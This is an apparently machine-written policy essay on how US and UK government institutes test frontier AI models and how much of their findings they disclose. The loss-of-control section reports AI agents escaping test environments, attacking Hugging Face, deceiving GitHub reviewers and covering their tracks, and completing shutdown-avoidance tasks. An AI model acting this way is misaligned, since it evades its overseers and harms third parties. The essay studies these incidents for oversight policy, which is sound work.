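The premise that governments lacked secret expertise on loss of control is true in a narrow sense. No government has decades of classified files on runaway AI models. The list of subjects in the TRAINS announcement on NIST's website doesn't include loss of control, although it ends with "and more". But the NSA and the NCSC had relevant knowledge because they study hackers, and a model that escapes onto other computers has to do much of what a human hacker does.

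Other experts worked outside the security agencies. METR, a research nonprofit, had written tests of how well models complete long tasks on their own. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped invent a widely used method of training models from human feedback, as his former colleague Christina Knight told Lawfare.

The table applies the four standards to each risk. The judgements are rough because tests of the same risk can differ more in quality than tests of different risks do.

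| Risk | Does the test measure the real danger? | Who knows the right answers? | Is the tester independent? | Do decision-makers believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, if cleared experts question the model | The Energy Department and its laboratories | The NNSA is independent of the developer | Anthropic acted on the NNSA's list of warning signs |
| Radiological devices | Partly; weak points at real sites are secret | Mostly specialists without clearances | OpenAI ran the main public test of its own model | Little public evidence |
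| Biological and chemical weapons | Partly; written answers can overstate laboratory success | Mostly working scientists | Developers make most of the published judgements | Yes; Anthropic restricts some models |
| Hacking | Largely, but practice networks often lack defenders | The target computer shows whether the attack worked | UK AISI is; the NSA also has uses for the models | Yes; British ministers warned businesses within days of a test |
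| Persuasion | Largely, for short conversations | Participants report whether their views changed | Yes, if an institute runs the test | Less; OpenAI's latest report does not rate it |
| Loss of control | Partly; a model may behave differently outside the test | Records show what the model did, but not how often it would do it elsewhere | UK AISI is | More since the incidents of 2026 |

Secret expertise does not seem to be the main reason some risks can be tested credibly. Nuclear weapons involve the most secret expertise, but they do not have the best public tests. OpenAI no longer rates nuclear risk before each major release, and Anthropic never published the NNSA's findings about Claude. Tests for hacking do better on most of the standards, largely because testers can see for themselves whether an attack worked.

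### What the institutes tested in late 2024

The first joint tests show what the two institutes could do before the TRAINS taskforce had much time to help them. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November, the day before US AISI announced the taskforce. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a report on OpenAI's o1.

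Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period before the model's release. Staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, fixed faults and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task, then ran each command it proposed and showed it the output until the model finished or ran out of steps.

To test hacking, the British institute used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that experts had written privately. The American institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges. The model usually had to find a hidden string of characters, so a computer could mark the result. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

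Both institutes also tested software skills. In the American institute's test, the model had to improve another AI model. A score of 0% meant no improvement, and 100% meant matching the best human result.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model in that report | o1 | Best other model in that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
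| British hacking tasks, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| American hacking tasks (Cybench) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| American AI development tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| British software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| British general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

A technical non-expert might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an apprentice has one to three years of professional security experience. The report on o1 gives two apprentice scores, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

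The apprentice scores are also very sensitive to small changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36% on 14 tasks in the November report and 46% on 13 tasks in the December one. Five successes out of 14 and six out of 13 would give those percentages, so one more success and one fewer task could look like a ten-point improvement in a month.

For biology, the American institute tested models on five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. With software tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did much worse on the other three parts. The o1 model appeared weaker than the experts on everything except tables. But o1 matched the experts on plans for copying and joining pieces of DNA when the testers used its most common answer from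 20 attempts at each question.

The American institute also rewrote some of the DNA questions so that o1 had to supply an answer instead of choosing one. o1's scores generally fell, although many of its wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. The testers used public questions and no secret knowledge to find that multiple-choice questions can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is.

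The British institute withheld its own biology results from both reports. It may have used sensitive questions, but it gave no reason.

### Did secret expertise enter these tests?

Neither report describes a classified, nuclear or radiological test. The British institute tested Claude with a private set of 115 requests for help with crime. The Home Office suggested new requests and better wording for existing ones, which is useful expertise but not the weapons knowledge the argument depends on.

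The o1 report contains better evidence of a security partnership. Within weeks of the TRAINS taskforce's launch, cyber experts from two of its members, the NSA and CISA, read records of the models' attempts at Cybench, a public test. They commented on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models might be able to do in real operations. The institutes didn't publish the comments, and there is no sign that the comments changed the scores, which came from automatic marking.

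Both institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. More time and better tools might have produced higher scores. The American biology tests left out knowledge of biological weapons. The institute said it was still uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risks, and the version it tested had trouble using tools.

The British hacking scale ran from 0 to 6, and none of the challenges reached the top two levels, which were reserved for the skills of national governments. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI called it "inherently difficult" to prepare automated tests at that level, because states put so much skill and money into their attacks. The British tests also left out knowledge of power stations and other essential services.

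Secret expertise should be most useful in filling these gaps. The NSA and GCHQ know what a state-level attack looks like, and a weapons scientist may know which laboratory skill matters most. The late-2024 tests therefore support a modest version of the argument, which is that institutes can measure ordinary skills without the agencies but need their help to test for the most serious threats.

### Why the institutes chose these risks

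AI companies had drawn up similar lists before either institute published a joint test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, covered catastrophic misuse and early signs that a model could act autonomously. That December, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework listed cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. TRAINS was created a year later, so it could not have caused these choices, though advice from government experts may have influenced them.

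American officials had chosen their priorities early too. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI singled out three dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and models that evade human control. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that she had been one of the driving forces behind the order, so she had helped set the institute's main concerns before she took it over.

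In UK AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, director Oliver Ilott and chief technology officer Jade Leung said that the institute focused on "the gravest of risks which are the sober responsibility of governments". They listed cyberattacks, resistance to human control and mass manipulation together as concerns that it should measure. They explained this focus by the seriousness of the harm and the duty of governments, and did not mention access to secrets.

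UK AISI has also described its tests as covering cyber, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous capabilities and safeguards. The list leaves out nuclear weapons, where an agency had secret knowledge to check a model's answers against, but includes autonomy, where none did. The institute may have done unpublicized nuclear work, but its public priorities are the opposite of what the argument predicts.

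Existing government mandates explain some of the pattern. Presidents and ministers find it easier to give a new task to an agency that already has staff, buildings and a budget for something similar. The Energy Department was the obvious choice for nuclear tests and the NSA for cyber ones. No agency had a similar mandate for autonomous AI, and Biden's 2024 memorandum assigned testing for autonomy risks to the institute itself. An agency that has guarded a subject for decades usually has both a mandate and secret expertise, so for nuclear weapons this explanation is hard to separate from the argument about secrets.

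The effect of official attitudes is easier to separate from that of expertise, because the lists of risks to test changed when governments did. The agencies' knowledge of weapons and runaway models was the same in June 2025 as it had been the previous autumn. Yet autonomy was on Biden's list of things to test and missing from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also decided to leave out bias and freedom of speech. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called this a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus", since "security" suggests an attacker while "safety" also covers things that go wrong on their own.

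A focus on attackers may also hide the dangers of a government's own use of AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* saw the work with Dstl as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, and warned that the systems themselves had security weaknesses. Dstl's scientists can help judge what a terrorist might do with a model, but they may be less willing to publicise a fault in a model that the armed forces want.

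The practical limits of testing probably mattered as much as politics. The institutes had a short time with each model. Hacking challenges with hidden strings and LAB-Bench's multiple-choice questions were ready to use, and a computer could mark thousands of attempts at either. In so short a time, testers can't easily study what an agent does over several months in a company's network or how millions of conversations affect an election.

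### Testing for loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't reliably stop or correct it. Testing for this is harder than testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for a reason that has little to do with secrecy. A person who wants to build a weapon supplies the bad intention, so testers only need to find out what the model can do. For loss of control, they also need to find out what the model would do without anyone asking.

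The British institute was already testing the first part in 2024. One set of tasks in the o1 report, called "Avoid Shutdown", told an agent to ensure that a program would write a particular value to a file after the testers had shut the agent down. The solution also had to survive an opponent who might stop any programs the agent had left running. The o1 model succeeded in 11% of attempts and solved 57% of the 28 versions at least once in ten tries, compared with 21% and 71% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another task asked for a fake version of Anthropic's online service that would steal users' access keys. o1 succeeded in 30% of attempts and Claude in 60%.

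METR had written both tasks and supplied just over half of the task sets in this part of the British tests. Anyone could judge success by checking the file or the fake service. So the institute had a reasonable test of whether an agent could outlast a shutdown, with a clear right answer and no classified information. But the agents were following instructions, so their scores don't show whether they would resist shutdown on their own.

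That second part is difficult partly because the behaviour may be rare. Suppose a model tries to escape its restrictions once in every 1,000 tasks. The chance that 50 test runs all look normal is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. Testers would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour once. A company that ran a million tasks would expect to see it about 1,000 times. For a rare fault, a company's own records may therefore be better evidence than a short government test.

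By 2026 the institute was seeing such behaviour in its own tests. It gave an Anthropic agent access to the open internet with the usual safeguards off, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*. The agent needed approval from human reviewers on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it studied real people's profiles, invented online identities and sent messages to persuade people to approve its requests. When someone questioned its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The agent was trying to insert malicious code, and failed only because human supervisors noticed and stepped in. The institute said that nobody had told the agent to behave this way.

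Anthropic objected that the set-up did not represent its normal products, and OpenAI said much the same about its own tested model. The objection is stronger here than it would be in a weapons test. Removing a model's filter is a fair way to find out what it knows, because a determined user might get round the filter. But when testers want to know how a model behaves when left alone, removing its safeguards may change that behaviour. The result shows that the agent could deceive people without being told to, but not how often the version that customers use would do so.

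In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test and attacked Hugging Face. TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test* quotes Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests AI models, as saying, "These models understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out." The article also reports that in March developers linked to Alibaba caught a model trying to mine cryptocurrency on its own initiative. In April, Anthropic's Mythos, which had started a test without internet access, emailed one of the company's safety leaders to tell him it was online.

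These cases have a major advantage over any test because the danger was real and an outside company could confirm part of the story. People didn't need a security clearance to see that an AI agent had entered a computer system without permission. Within days of the Hugging Face attack becoming public, two members of Congress proposed requiring developers to build an off switch into their most powerful models. Public evidence had convinced politicians that loss of control was believable, without an agency vouching for it.

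But incidents are a poor substitute for tests. They reveal a risk only after it has caused harm, and nobody controls the conditions, so it is hard to compare models. OpenAI apparently failed to notice the attack early enough to warn Hugging Face, and Ladish expects models to get better at hiding what they do. A low number of reported incidents could therefore mean safer models or worse monitoring.

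Testing methods have also lagged. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, says that earlier methods checked only whether an agent achieved the final result, such as booking a flight. They would miss an agent that booked the right flight with a stolen card. To catch this, testers have to read the agent's steps, which takes much longer than checking a hidden string.

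The British persuasion research had fewer of these problems. The AI Security Institute published large-scale experiments on conversational AI in the journal *Science*, where other researchers could examine the methods. Intelligence agencies know a lot about foreign propaganda and might have helped choose the topics, but the main result came from the participants. Together with the hacking tests, this is strong evidence that a risk is easy to test when testers can safely produce the effect and observe it directly.

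### More accurate, or easier to trust?

No published comparison shows cleared experts correcting the judgement of uncleared ones, so the claim that secret expertise makes tests more accurate rests mostly on reasoning. That reasoning is very strong for nuclear weapons, because the information needed to check a model's answers is itself secret. It is fairly strong for attacks on well-defended networks and only plausible for biology.

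Secrecy can also make a test less accurate because fewer people can spot mistakes. In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open model the same public set of school maths problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The institutes shared their code and records and traced the differences to limits on answer length and the way their software read the answers. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%.

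The American and British institutes gave the same model a reading test. The American institute put more work into its prompts, and the model scored 82.7%, compared with 73.3% in the British test. The questions had agreed answers, so secret knowledge would not have prevented the gap. An agency that tests a model alone on a classified network could make the same kind of error and never find out.

There is better evidence that official involvement makes results easier to trust. In December 2024 Kelly said that policymakers would struggle to recommend safeguards while the science was unsettled, and that existing ones could be easy to bypass (Reuters' *AI safety is hard to steer with science in flux, US official says* (2024)). Her British colleagues had just shown that one known trick could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 78% of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five. Officials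 who can't assess the science themselves have to rely on how much they trust the tester, so a minister is likely to take a warning about nerve agents more seriously from Dstl than from a company that sells AI.

Independence from the companies may be enough to earn that trust. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework." Security experts widely cited the institute's cyber findings on Mythos Preview. The institute didn't need a secret agency's endorsement because those experts could judge the work themselves.

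Claims based on secret knowledge are most persuasive to people inside government. Officials never disclosed the threat behind their order against Anthropic's Fable 5, and many cybersecurity leaders outside government rejected the order. The US institute can also lose outsiders' trust if it seems subject to political pressure. Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Secretary that the institute had pushed out its new leader, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. He wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer. Knowing more about weapons can't restore trust lost this way, because people doubt whether the institute is free to report what it finds.

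Governments could measure the gains in accuracy and trust separately by having uncleared specialists grade a model's answers before a cleared team does. If the cleared team changed many of the grades, secret expertise would have made the test more accurate. If it changed few but officials acted only after the agency confirmed the grades, the agency's main contribution would have been its reputation. A second cleared team could repeat the test to catch software errors. Britain and the United States are well placed to do this for each other because they have exchanged some nuclear-weapon information under a treaty since 1958.

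## What can outsiders check when the results are secret?

When CAISI published an assessment of a model, other researchers could repeat part of the work and dispute the rest. Outsiders can at most confirm that a secret test took place. CAISI's public work shrank after June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing, and the government has not publicly explained why. The government could disclose much more without helping anyone build a weapon or break into a network.

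### An assessment that readers could check

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and chose them in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Two were not public. One was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and the other was a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles. The table shows seven of the nine.

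| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
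| Combined score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

CAISI calculated the combined score with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The chance of a correct answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI's software finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

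Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek's model and repeat the public tests. CAISI listed its settings, the software it used to run the model as an agent, and the limits on how much text the model could process. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it had installed the model correctly.

CAISI's details also let readers find weak points. The 32% for hacking is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest. The eight-month gap depends on CAISI's choice to weight each field equally, which made the single hacking benchmark count as much as three mathematics contests combined. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests. Weighting the nine benchmarks equally would probably shrink the gap between those two models.

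The cost comparison has a similar problem. CAISI found DeepSeek cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks and described the two as similarly capable. GPT-5.4 mini's combined score was 749 ± 46, 51 points below DeepSeek's, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 54 points. CAISI's figures therefore don't establish which model is more capable.

Readers can also compare the result with an earlier estimate by UK AISI, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI's estimate of eight months is compatible with this because it covered all five fields, whereas UK AISI measured only hacking, using short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on practice networks.

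Published figures also let outsiders check politicians' claims. When CAISI released an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". Readers could check that claim against the published scores.

However, most of this openness concerned Chinese models. CAISI also published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed "national security evaluations" of hacking, chemistry and biology separately from its "rapid-fire" evaluations of Chinese models, and named published reports only for the Chinese models. The most detailed public reports on American models were still the joint reports with Britain from late 2024. So even before June 2026, outsiders saw little of the testing that might affect an American company's release.

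### How complete was the halt?

In June, The Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing, in a story the Hindustan Times also carried. Its unnamed sources said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the order, which was to last while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said the administration was "working closely together", but in her published statement she neither confirmed nor denied the order.

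According to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the announcement in May. Removing it concealed very little, since news outlets had already reported the agreements.

The halt was only partial. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released a summary of a new assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The full version, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

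A joint British and American report on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed six days later. Both reports appeared before officials finished the executive order's testing framework on 3 August, so the instruction to stop publishing either had an exception for Chinese models or was looser than the newspaper's sources believed. In November, months after the framework was finished, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

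Readers can also check less in the Kimi K3 report than in the DeepSeek one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in UK AISI's 32-step practice attack, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. It doesn't name those models, so readers can't compare the figure with the developers' claims about them.

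CAISI also reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, which Representative Ro Khanna complained about in August. He pointed out that under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". The omission is hard to explain as a precaution against hackers, because they gain nothing from learning that a chatbot avoids certain political subjects.

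### What Congress asked

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement in testing but asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on CAISI's work, and that its findings about security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

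On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers at home and abroad might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process in Washington could cut off American ones without notice.

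Khanna then wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, asking for the specific reasons for blocking CAISI's reports, removing the agreements from its website and replacing two directors in three months. He set a deadline of 1 September.

No official reply to any of these letters is publicly known. In October, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years. She gave it and the Energy Department until 6 November to respond, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covered all her requests, so it isn't evidence of a refusal to discuss AI testing in particular. But Commerce runs the institute and Energy does the nuclear tests. Minority-party members can't issue subpoenas on their own.

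### Who does the institute answer to?

The institute is still part of the Commerce Department, although its staff reportedly also answer informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute.

White House involvement in managing CAISI seems to have started around April, two months before the executive order and the halt to publication. A senior Commerce official said in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, according to a story in The Information that Reuters summarised. The October plan to move three senior staff to the White House would have deepened that existing involvement.

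An informal arrangement has no published terms, so outsiders can't tell whether White House officials see findings first or may ask for changes. Critics fear that someone has softened findings. There is no public evidence of this, but such evidence would be hard to find when neither the draft nor the final report is public.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national-security matter that requires secrecy, and that this overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. He thinks officials should explain such decisions in public.

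The best argument for a closer relationship is that independence had not given the institute much influence. It seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to take them offline in June, and its director had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that this work had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among senior advisers and business leaders. An institute that answers to the White House might at least be listened to, and perhaps get a larger budget.

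Advisers who want a particular answer may listen only to the findings that support it. Testers can also gain influence by publishing their results, as UK AISI did in Britain with its tests of Mythos Preview.

### When is secrecy justified?

The Kimi K3 report shows the choice testers face over whether to publish their findings. Moonshot AI was due to make the model free to download within four days when UK AISI and CAISI publicly reported that Kimi K3 had completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. That information would have been useful to criminals looking for a free hacking tool.

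They could also have learned it by trying the model themselves. The manager of a small company's network is much less likely to run such a test, and needed the warning more. UK AISI and CAISI also gave some reassurance. On a public test with 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of them. Publishing was probably right in this case because the model was about to become available to everyone.

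Secrecy is more justified when an unreleased closed model has found flaws that nobody has patched. A detailed report could lead attackers to those flaws before defenders fix them. That reason weakens as patches go out, so testers could delay the report rather than withhold it permanently.

The Pentagon used a broader argument in 2026, when its weapons-testing office took all its public reports offline. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts, but some of the reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary could have kept copies.

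The law requires the office to publish its annual reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued that publication helps get dangerous faults fixed before they injure or kill service members. Critics also noted that the Pentagon had cut the office's staff by about 74% the year before. Outsiders will find it hard to judge a security argument for secrecy, because even a sincere one can benefit officials who want less scrutiny.

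Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to catch what government testers miss. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet in August, after the joint assessment came out, during a performance test run by someone else. UK AISI and CAISI had not reported any such behaviour in their preliminary work. They ran only a few tests, so they may not have seen it. The discovery was possible because people outside government could use the model. If a government test of a closed model missed something similar, far fewer people could notice.

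### What developers disclose

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the tests it went through. The card can be the only public sign that a government test took place. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 named CAISI and described a week of testing but gave no results.

Transformer reported that later cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US's CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported problems to the companies privately. Readers can't tell which from the cards, even though CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models.

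A developer could fill much of this gap with a few sentences. It could name each government body that tested the model, and say which version each body tested and how many days it had access. It could also say whether the testers raised a concern and whether the company changed anything as a result. A sentence such as "the agency reported a concern about chemistry, and we added a filter" doesn't reveal which of the model's answers caused the concern.

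Companies write their own cards, though, and have a reason to leave out embarrassing results. A government could reduce this problem by publishing its own list of completed tests. If a test on the list were missing from a company's card, reporters would know to ask about it.

UK AISI does something similar when it announces tests in advance. Its study of two open-weight models explained why it had chosen them and said it would test Kimi K3 the same way once the weights were public. Readers then know a result is due, which makes an awkward one harder to drop quietly. But the UK doesn't publish everything either. The joint reports of 2024 omit the biology results.

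### Ways to disclose part of a result

Agencies have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Option | What outsiders would learn | What would stay secret | Who could spot a wrong result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold, secret test | Which models the government expects to test | The questions and scores | Nobody outside |
| Summary verdict with its uncertainty | How dangerous testers think a model is, and how sure they are | The questions and answers | Outsiders, if public tests strongly disagree |
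| Yearly statistics | How many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what outcome | The individual findings | Nobody outside |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Whether a second team agrees | The evidence both teams saw | The reviewers |
| Report to a congressional committee | Any unclassified summary | The classified annex | Committee staff with the right skills |
| Developer's system card | Which bodies tested the model, and any fix | The agency's evidence | Outsiders, rarely |

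The usual precedent for a public threshold is the use of encryption key lengths in export rules. De Mooy suggests a similar public screen for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether the government will want to review its model.

The easiest screen to apply is the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal rule set the line at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need:

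6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

A developer could therefore work out in advance that its model would be above the European threshold and below the American one. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce the same ability with less of it. De Mooy notes that a little extra training afterwards can also improve a model without taking it over the threshold. She therefore wants officials to use the number only to decide which models to examine. A published threshold shows outsiders who gets tested, but not the results.

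Outsiders could learn more from summary verdicts, provided they include the uncertainty. Suppose the secret threshold is success in half of all attempts at an attack, and a model succeeds in 60%. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from 31% to 83%, so the model's true success rate may well be below the threshold. With 60 in 100, the interval is about 50% to 69%, so a verdict that the model exceeds the threshold is much more reliable. An agency could publish the number of attempts without describing the attack.

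The agency could also compare one model with another, as CAISI does. A statement that a new model did about as well on the secret tests as a named public model from February would be useful to a hospital's security team. Outside researchers could then check whether public tests put the two models at a similar level. A mismatch would be a reason to ask the agency to look again, but it wouldn't prove a mistake, since the secret tests may measure something different.

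De Mooy also proposes yearly unclassified figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. She thinks classification should protect technical findings but not the fact that a review happened. These figures would take little effort to produce. They might identify individual models when only a few companies take part, but outsiders can already infer much of that from the companies' release dates.

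Outside reviewers with security clearances could look for errors, which the public can't do with a summary. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as assessors could publish a short statement after each review, saying whether they had access to all the evidence and whether they agreed with the agency. Readers would still have to take the results on trust, but from two organisations instead of one.

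Congressional committees already receive secret briefings on intelligence and weapons, so they could receive test results the same way. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex, which is a workable format but depends on officials replying. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should lead to a notice to an inspector general or Congress, and that the testing scheme should expire after repeated failures unless Congress renews it. A committee that receives the results may also lack the staff to judge them, and its members can't repeat in public what they learned in a secret briefing.

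An altered finding would be the hardest problem to detect, because outsiders can't tell a softened summary from an honest one. Testers could guard against this by giving a copy of their results to the department's inspector general before anyone in the White House sees them. The inspector general could later compare that copy with the version officials used and say publicly whether the conclusions matched.
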